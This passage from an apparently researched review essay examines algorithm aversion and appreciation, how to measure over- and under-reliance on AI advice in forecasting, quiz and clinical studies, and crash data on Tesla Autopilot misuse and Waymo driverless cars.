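The evidence on how fast trust falls is harder to reconcile. The fairest comparison in the 2015 data is the study in which the human was a stranger, because people may be reluctant to learn from their own mistakes. Among people who saw only the model's forecasts, confidence in the model fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than the 0.32-point fall in confidence in the stranger among people who saw only the stranger's forecasts. But among people who saw both, confidence fell by 0.43 for the model and only 0.14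 for the stranger, so some of the asymmetry remains even when people are not judging their own forecasts.

Other tests have also produced evidence against the schema. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* found no sign of it in a new application of AI, then tested a task closer to those in which earlier researchers had found it. People generally trusted human support more, whatever the task. They preferred a technical system only when they imagined it assessing them instead of helping them.

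People may still hold algorithms to a stricter standard than human experts, even if they don't believe algorithms meet it. The representative survey in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* found that respondents would accept fewer errors of some kinds, such as overlooking suitable job applicants, from algorithms than from human experts. Someone with this attitude might reject an algorithm for being imperfect even if they never expected it to be perfect.

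### A preference for near-perfect answers

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, an explanation that does not depend on beliefs about machines. On this account, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one that is off by 10 and one that is off by 12.

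Someone with this preference may choose the forecaster that is worse on average. Suppose a program's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The program's average error is 4, compared with 5 for the person. But if dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, the program causes 2 units of dissatisfaction every time, while the person causes about 1.6 on average.

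Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which participants chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the model more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off. In another experiment it describes, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often as the outcome became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

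Dietvorst and Bharti point out in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* that, if they are right, better technology will not cure algorithm aversion in unpredictable areas such as investment. For example, when relapses are unpredictable, people who want a near-perfect prediction may reject even the best program and turn to a doctor, who cannot give them one either.

A desire for perfection explains some choices better than others. In the larger 2015 airline study, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among those who thought so, 63% chose the model if they had not seen its forecasts, compared with 55% if they had. Since both figures come from people who thought the model more likely to be perfect, a desire for perfection cannot account for the difference.

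A preference for perfect answers does not usually justify choosing human judgement over the model. In the airline task, the model was exactly right about 12% of the time and the participants about 4%, so even someone who cared only about perfect answers should have chosen the model. The mistake was to believe that human judgement must be exactly right more often because it varies more.

The preference can be reasonable when only a perfect forecast is rewarded. In an office sweepstake that pays only for the exact score, being off by one goal is as bad as being off by five, so it makes sense to choose whichever forecaster is exactly right most often. But for a manager ordering stock, a forecast that is wrong by 1,000 units usually costs more than one that is wrong by 100. Rejecting the better algorithm in the hope of a perfect forecast is disuse in this case.

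The way engineers build models may be partly to blame for people rejecting them. In a study in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), about 250 people saw how many of the five petals on each of 35 flowers were spotted, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 and the most common number was 5. About 68% of people predicted 5 or close to it. Many statistical models minimise the squared error, which here means predicting 3.2. That forecast avoids large errors, but it is never exactly right because no flower has 3.2 spotted petals.

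In two similar tasks, the participants who did best on a short numeracy test were the most likely to choose the most common outcome, so confusion alone does not explain the choice. Across 16 studies, Dietvorst also found that people preferred models built to be right more often over models built to avoid large errors. A designer whose users need exact answers could give them the first kind of model, which might reduce disuse without having to persuade anyone to tolerate more mistakes.

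The credit scoring survey provides contrary evidence. Its respondents' willingness to accept algorithmic errors showed no sign of diminishing sensitivity and no link with their appetite for risk. But the survey is a less direct test than the experiments because respondents said how many errors they would accept instead of choosing between forecasters.

### Snow forecasts and two kinds of error

None of these experiments compared different reasons for an algorithm's errors. People might reasonably forgive a forecast that failed because the weather is unpredictable but not one that failed because the program made an arithmetic error. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) came closest to testing this.

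Students advised an imaginary school on whether to close, which it should do if at least six inches of snow fell. Each time, the student saw a forecasting service's prediction, made a decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. Each service made ten forecasts, and following them all would give the right decision either seven or nine times. Forecasts that led to the wrong decision were always off by two inches. Every student used one service that gave only a forecast and another that also showed the weather data behind it, such as temperature and wind direction.

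In the first experiment, the weather data always agreed with the forecast, so when a forecast was wrong, the service had read the data correctly but the weather had turned out differently. In the second, the data agreed with the snow that fell, so a wrong forecast meant the service had miscalculated. Short analysed results from 202 students in the first experiment and 161 in the second.

Students followed the forecasts about equally often in both experiments (*p* = 0.33), and their trust ratings for each forecast did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was in their ratings of each service after its last forecast, which were lower in the second experiment (*p* = 0.04).

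This is poor evidence that people forgive chance slightly more than miscalculation. The difference tended to appear for the service that showed no weather data, where the two experiments were identical and students could not have known why a forecast had failed. It may have come from chance differences between the two groups of students, or from their experience with the other service.

The similar reliance also does not prove that people treat the two kinds of error alike. The students had to work out from four clues that the service had miscalculated, and several found the weather symbols confusing. In a better test, researchers would assign people to one of the two explanations at random and tell them why each forecast had failed.

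Short's students were much more tolerant of errors than participants in the 2015 studies. They followed one service more than 80% of the time, though it was right seven times in ten, and followed the better service about 90% of the time. Few of them stopped following a service after its first error. But students who saw no weather data had no other information to use, whereas participants in the 2015 studies had a rival forecaster. Most of the students also said that they trusted weather forecasts in everyday life, where they must have learned that forecasts are sometimes wrong.

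There was still some disuse, since students using the better service made more wrong decisions than they would have by following every forecast. They also overestimated its error rate, remembering it as 16% in the first experiment and 18% in the second when it was actually 10%. They remembered the poorer service's error rate about right. One error in ten forecasts may be easier to exaggerate than three, especially if it is the only one a person saw.

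Showing students the weather data did not help them as much as they thought, though about four in five in each experiment preferred the service that showed it. In the first experiment, the data made their decisions less accurate because it gave them reasons to depart from the forecast without showing when the forecast was wrong. In the second, the data could have exposed the errors, and students followed the forecasts less often when they had it. Their accuracy did not improve, so they must have rejected good forecasts along with bad ones.

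### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found what psychologists call algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion. In six experiments published in 2019, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating numbers from a picture and predicting the popularity of songs. Researchers asked to predict the outcome of one experiment expected the reverse.

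These results conflict less with the 2015 studies than they seem to. The people who preferred the algorithm's advice had not seen the algorithm err, and the 2015 participants who had not seen the model's forecasts were also more confident in it than in the human. This preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another adviser's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts followed the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

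The size of an error also affects whether people reject an algorithm. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants learned how large an error either an AI or a human forecaster had made. Their aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. People therefore respond to evidence about accuracy, even if they require more of it from a machine.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants in total, to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People tended to prefer AI only if they saw it as more capable than humans and did not think the task required attention to an individual's circumstances. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age, according to the business school MIT Sloan. But MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes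 say no* (2025) reports that patients often prefer a human doctor, even if an AI system is better at recognising skin cancer in images, because they want someone to consider their particular case.

The same review found more appreciation in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour. A company that only asks its staff what they think of a forecasting program may therefore underestimate how often they ignore it.

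Another synthesis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a modest aversion, with an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a typical response to AI is less favourable than about 58% of responses to the alternative. They also found that the effect depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it.

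Of these conditions, seeing an algorithm err has the strongest evidence for turning people against it, because experimenters assigned that experience at random and the result held in two different tasks. People are also harder on an algorithm when it competes with their own judgement. The role of personal attention is less certain, because Qin and colleagues had coders rate the need for it in each study and then compared the studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Since aversion varies with these conditions, a single figure cannot describe both a shopper who has never seen a program fail and a professional whose forecasts an algorithm would replace.

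### Letting people adjust the forecast

People like to keep some control over a forecast, so in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants change an algorithm's forecasts. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and the algorithm's. Those who could change the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more likely to use the imperfect algorithm, and they forecast better as a result.

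More people accepted the algorithm when they could modify it even slightly, and the size of the permitted change made little difference. Those who could modify it were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts.

A strict limit on adjustments also limits how much they can reduce accuracy. If people can move each forecast by no more than two points, they can add at most two points to its average error. In the first 2015 study, the model's average error was 22.1 percentiles and the participants' was 26.6. Suppose that half of a group would reject this model if they could not change its forecasts, but everyone would accept it with a two-point allowance. The group's average error would be about 24.3 with the fixed model and at most 24.1 with the allowance, even if everyone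 moved every forecast two points in the wrong direction. With a five-point allowance, the average error could reach 27.1, slightly worse than if nobody used the model.

Real adjustments should do less harm than this, because some of them will be in the right direction. A sales manager who knows that a rival shop is about to close may well improve a forecast that omits the closure. But *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites research in which people made forecasts worse by seeing patterns in random variation. It also cites research in which the harm came from optimism, and from small changes people made to feel that a forecast was their own. People who adjust forecasts for that last reason should be content if they are allowed only very small changes, which would reduce accuracy only slightly.

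## Studies of people using AI advice that count both errors

An adjusted forecast shows how far a person moved away from the algorithm, but not what the person would have said alone. Most researchers who study AI advice record both by having people answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this design or a longer version of it. A few gave people the advice from the start, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot but doesn't show whether the advice changed their answers.

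### How to score the two errors

The two answers reveal a mistake in reliance only when either the person or the AI starts out right and the other starts out wrong. If the person is wrong and the AI is right, the person has a chance to be helped. If the person is right and the AI is wrong, the AI has a chance to mislead them. The error rates are therefore

under-reliance = chances to be helped that the person missed / all chances to be helped

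over-reliance = times the AI misled the person / all chances to mislead them.

Many papers instead report the shares of cases that people got right, using terms that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI's advice was right, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they kept when the advice was wrong. A perfect user scores 100% on both. Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

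Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with these results:

| First answer | AI's advice | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This person missed 12 of 30 chances to be helped, so their under-reliance rate is 40%. The AI misled them 3 times out of 10, so their over-reliance rate is 30%. They finished with 75 right answers, more than the 60 they got alone but fewer than the AI's 80.

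Their final answer agreed with the AI's 81 times, and they changed their answer 21 times. Suppose a second person starts with the same answers and gets the same advice, but follows it on only 11 of the 30 questions where it would have helped and on all 10 where it was wrong. This person also agrees with the AI 81 times and changes 21 answers, but gets only 61 right. So neither agreement nor switching measures either error, although eight of the 22 studies in the review reported agreement and eight reported switching.

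Researchers also disagree about what to divide by. Ten of the 22 studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. By that method, the first person's over-reliance rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%, and their under-reliance rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. Over-reliance now looks like a much bigger problem than under-reliance, mainly because the count includes ten questions the person had got wrong before seeing any advice.

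*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, scored tutors and lay people for over-reliance in this way. A control group that saw no AI suggestions also received an over-reliance score, though a lower one, so only the difference between the groups can be due to the AI.

These scores also depend on who decides which answers are right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people who labelled medical images with AI help had an over-reliance rate of 15.6% when judged against the original labels. The rate fell to 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist standard and dropped the ambiguous images, leaving 27 of the original 50. Under the new labels, 101 decisions no longer counted as over-reliance, but 51 others that had looked correct now did.

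### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* used the two-answer design with 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Before each round or game, a team picked two AI teammates from a pool, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far. On the questions relevant here, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer. The study recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

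The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. Together they were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% a team would have scored by choosing the correct AI whenever either AI was right.

The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. These percentages have different denominators, so their ratio of 2.3 does not show how much more common misses were. The study's breakdown lists 998 chances to be helped and 666 right first answers, which implies about 39 misses and 11 cases of being misled.

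Those denominators add up to 1,664, but the study reports only 1,440 decisions, and no decision can belong to both groups. The study's accuracy figures imply only about 550 chances to be helped. If so, the 39 misses would be about 7% of them. The teams still missed help more often than they were misled, but the exact rates are uncertain.

| | Missed a chance to be helped | Misled after a right first answer |
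|---|---|---|
| **The AIs agreed with each other** | 0.7% of 417 | 0% of 421 |
| **The AIs disagreed** | 6.2% of 581 | 4.5% of 245 |
| **An AI repeated the team's first answer** | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| **Neither AI repeated it** | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Both errors were more common when the AIs disagreed. Support from one AI almost always stopped a team from giving up a right answer, but it also led teams to keep wrong answers when the other AI was right. About half of the misses came from just 31 such cases.

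The study attributes these misses to confirmation bias, but keeping the answer was usually sensible. By the study's counts, a team and one AI were right and the other AI wrong in at least 183 cases, compared with 31 in which the dissenting AI was right. A team that always sided with the majority would have been right in about six out of seven such cases. By the decision maker's standard, these misses were not disuse, because they resulted mostly from following a good rule.

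Another major reason the overall miss rate was low is that the players often had no firm answer of their own. They missed 1.1% of chances to be helped when they were unsure and 16.9% when they were confident.

On another type of question, any player or AI could answer first, and a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game if it did badly. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. Teams muted later than the ideal moment 73% of the time, which is misuse, and too early 18% of the time, which is disuse. The early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of 20 questions.

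These results depend on the questions, which the organisers commissioned to suit the different strengths of people and AIs. Of these questions, 45% were harder for the humans and 11% were harder for the AIs, so the teams had many more chances to gain from advice than to lose by it.

### Doctors who answer before and after seeing AI advice

Earlier experiments with doctors often looked only for over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct readings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment does not show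 how often doctors reject good advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted both errors among 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After answering, the physicians saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

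The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with CORA. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians still gave a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where they had been wrong alone and CORA was right. CORA misled them in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right alone and it was wrong.

The two rates are almost identical, but the physicians missed help more than three times as often as they were misled, because CORA was right much more often than they were. They also changed six right answers to wrong ones when CORA was right. In all, they got 67 questions wrong by departing from CORA's correct advice and 31 right by rejecting its wrong advice, so accepting every answer would have given them 36 more right answers. Their selective approach was better only if following wrong advice does more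 than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true of some treatments, but the study can't test it because it used exam questions.

Chanda and colleagues warn that some of the improvement might have come from thinking again. This seems to have played little part, because when the physicians and CORA were both wrong at first, none of the 44 answers became right on a second look. But those questions were probably harder than average, so a second look might have helped more on the others.

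*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) offers partial evidence from 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. Junior specialists listed the right diagnosis first in 34.6% of cases, the AI in 57.3%, and a senior specialist in 65.9%. After seeing the AI's output, five junior specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but they also sometimes adopted wrong ones. The AI was wrong in 43% of the cases, so not every uncorrected diagnosis was a missed chance to use good advice.

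In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed suggestions during some of the consultations, chosen at random. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each consultation. After statistical adjustment, the right diagnosis was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it.

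The assistant also ran when the doctors could not see its suggestions, which showed how often they would reach its wrong diagnoses on their own. Their first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they could not. Without the second figure, the AI would seem to have caused many errors that the doctors would have made anyway. The 17-percentage-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

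In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The wrong suggestions may have misled them, but the cases the tool got wrong may also have been harder for anyone to diagnose.

### Remedies and their side effects

Making people more reluctant to follow AI advice will reduce over-reliance, but it may increase under-reliance by more. Suppose a general warning makes the first person in the invented example change a third fewer answers, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The warning would prevent one error, because they would make two bad changes instead of three, but it would cause six, because they would make 12 good changes instead of 18.

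**Explanations.** The citations in Chanda and colleagues' study were associated with this kind of trade-off, in the opposite direction.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians missed a chance to be helped** | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| **CORA misled them** | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When the physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they were much less likely to miss correct advice but far more likely to be misled by wrong advice. CORA was right more often when its citations appeared to support its answer, but the physicians gave this too much weight, both when they saw support and when they didn't. Even where they saw no support, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases in which either it or the physician was right, but not both. By being sceptical in those 75 cases, the physicians avoided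 23 errors but made 33 others.

These figures cannot show that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The groups in which CORA was wrong were also very small.

In the quiz study, explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made the players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question, but these features were poor signs that the AI was right. Evidence that it had understood the question and reasoned coherently was a much better sign. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists two common kinds of explanation as having no effect on appropriate reliance: similar examples and the features that most influenced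 the AI.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK rated an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Some had first seen that rotating or blurring an image slightly could change the prediction a great deal. This warning affected their ratings of individual predictions inconsistently, and had no clear effect on their overall trust once the researchers allowed for differences between people. Participants' ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, and adding the introductory information explained only about 3% more. Because participants only gave ratings and never accepted or rejected advice, the study cannot show how the warning affected either error.

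**Expressions of uncertainty.** An accurate confidence score should help with both errors, because it shows people which advice to follow and which to question. But Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that language models tend to sound confident and cannot yet express uncertainty reliably. Different models may also use different scales. When the quiz players chose between conflicting answers by comparing confidence scores, they were right only slightly more than half the time. The review of 22 studies also lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

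The review rates "cognitive forcing" as helpful, which means making people think before they can accept advice, for example by committing to their own answer first. It also gives a good rating to changing how much effort it takes to check advice. But according to the review's tables, the studies behind these two ratings measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. They can show that people accepted bad advice less often, but the same people may also have rejected good advice more often. The evidence for second opinions is more balanced because the studies behind that rating measured both errors.

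Slowing people down also takes time, so, like checking advice, it makes most sense where mistakes are costly.

**Letting users correct the AI.** People are more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they can adjust it, but correcting an AI's mistakes can lower their opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked people to review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Whether they believed it was learning from them made no difference. Redrawing a box probably makes a mistake more memorable.

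In two further experiments, people adjusted a system's list of the words that best showed what a text was about, a choice that is partly a matter of opinion. Making these corrections did not lower their trust in the system. The effect may therefore depend on whether users see a correction as fixing a fault or expressing a preference. Adding a correction tool to an accurate system may encourage disuse when the task has clear right answers, though Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy, not whether people stopped using the system.

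### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Many of these remedies are meant to calibrate people's trust, on the assumption that better reliance will follow. Two groups of critics object for different reasons.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* argues for measuring behaviour, because ratings of trust do not show whether someone accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. A person may rate an AI highly just because it agrees with them. Ratings may also fail to separate trust from similar judgements. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, people rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so the participants seem to have treated the three questions as almost the same.

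Benk and Sokol object to treating reliance as the main question. They distinguish making a choice from choosing how to make it. Following an AI is one way to decide, and others include applying a rule, taking a small reversible step or asking someone else. A person must also work out what they want and which options they have. When researchers present a fixed question and one recommendation, they have already settled all of this, so their experiment cannot show whether the AI helps with the hardest part of deciding.

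Some researchers have proposed measuring reliance with statistical decision theory, which compares people with an ideal user who knows the value of every outcome. Benk and Sokol argue that this works only when someone has already defined the problem. They would prefer to judge whether a decision reflected the person's goals and whether the person chose a suitable way to make it. They admit that this is difficult and that most people would find it absurd to call a hiker's choice successful if it ended in a head injury.

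Researchers can calculate both error rates only when a task has a right answer, so counting behaviour does not answer this criticism. The review acknowledges that researchers developed its measures mostly for tasks with fixed answers, and that there is often no fixed answer against which to check the output of generative AI.

The case for measuring behaviour is strong for questions that have settled answers. As in the forecasting experiments, well-calibrated trust would not have been enough for Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who also needed to know how often they were wrong themselves and how harmful each error would be. It therefore seems better to aim for fewer harmful errors, and to ask about trust to explain those that remain. The AI's record may persuade people who reject good advice because they underrate the AI, but those who overrate themselves need to see their own record. Benk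 and Sokol are right that calibration is a poor goal for questions without settled answers, but they have not yet shown how to tell whether their alternative leads to better decisions.

### From a short experiment to daily use

The two-answer design may change what it measures. People have to commit to an answer before they see the advice, which is one of the remedies for over-reliance. A doctor whose screen shows the AI's diagnosis from the start has no such protection, so these experiments may underestimate over-reliance in daily use. They may also overestimate under-reliance if people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given.

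The participants are also often unlike real users. In 20 of the review's 22 studies, they were lay people or online workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Chanda and colleagues recruited physicians, but asked them not to consult colleagues or textbooks and never told them whether CORA had been right. A doctor at work could often look up a doubtful answer, and might learn over several months which of the AI's suggestions to question.

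The quiz players learned, even in sessions of about two hours. Their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament, and they became much better at choosing between AIs that disagreed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) followed clinicians in real clinics, where an AI tool reviewed their work during visits and gave a red warning for serious concerns. Among clinicians who could see the warnings, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without the tool. The clinicians seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. In a short experiment, a person's first answer is taken as what they would do without AI. After months of use, however, the AI may have improved that answer too, and an experiment that ignored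 this would underestimate what people lose by rejecting the AI.

Long use could also make the first answer worse. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people who let AI do their thinking will lose the skills they need to check it. They also had language models label 1,339 reported AI incidents, and found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of them over the past decade. Like accident files, such a database undercounts under-reliance. For example, patients seldom learn that a doctor dismissed a correct suggestion.

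## Road data: misuse of driver assistance and disuse of driverless cars

Car crashes are easier to count than dismissed diagnoses. Police record crashes whether a person or a computer was driving, and US companies must report crashes involving their automated cars. Researchers can measure the harm from both misuse and disuse in crashes and injuries, although the best evidence on misuse comes from cars with driver assistance and the best evidence on disuse comes from driverless cars.

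Driver assistance (Level 2 automation) can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city, and needs nobody at the wheel. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, notes that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. A passenger in a driverless car has nothing to supervise, and their main decision is whether to ride.

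### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was allegedly in use. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Another 145 cars left the road after losing grip, and 111 did so after the driver apparently switched off the automatic steering by mistake.

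The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators established how the driver had responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks, so the checks were too weak.

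The accidental switch-offs resemble the Asiana crash. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough disabled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds.

NHTSA put much of the blame on Autopilot's design. Rival systems let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to overtrust it. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Parasuraman and Riley would classify Autopilot's design as abuse that promotes misuse.

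Some of the drivers in the 211 crashes might have been just as inattentive without Autopilot, so Autopilot did not necessarily add 211 crashes. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The investigation is strong evidence that misuse contributed to deaths, but it does not show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

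Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which mode was on. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of them, almost 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy works, citing 20 later crashes. Its testers had found no difference in when the warnings began if the camera was obscured, as PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports. The query appears to still be open.

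A separate investigation concerns FSD, Tesla's more capable assistance system. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, FSD either did not detect that road conditions had impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only just before impact. Drivers who take the lack of an alert to mean that the cameras have a clear view would be especially vulnerable to this fault.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

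Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) compares Waymo's cars, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, with human drivers. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review, according to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026).

Comparing driverless cars fairly with human drivers requires a benchmark for how many crashes people would have had on the same miles. Scanlon and colleagues combined crash and mileage records for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with data on traffic at different hours. Waymo's cars drive more in dense areas and late at night than most people do, and human crash rates are highest there and then. People driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars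 would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties.

| Crash outcome | Waymo compared with the benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| **Airbag deployment** | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| **Serious or fatal injury** | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Even without the adjustment for place and time, the rate of injury crashes would be about 69% to 75% lower. The intervals allow for chance but not for every possible error in the benchmark.

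The company's own running total, Waymo's *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and divides the injury crashes by type. These are the largest groups:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicles crossing at an intersection** | 404 | 15 |
| **One vehicle running into the back of another** | 169 | 88 |
| **Pedestrian** | 93 | 7 |
| **Single vehicle** | 72 | 2 |
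| **One vehicle moving sideways into another** | 68 | 12 |
| **Cyclist** | 65 | 9 |

An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the same 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, and its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction. But it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether other companies' cars crash less often than people do.

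In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers independently of Waymo. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each driverless crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (interval 60% to 75%).

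Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Some results for individual groups were very uncertain. For example, the cars' rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but that was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

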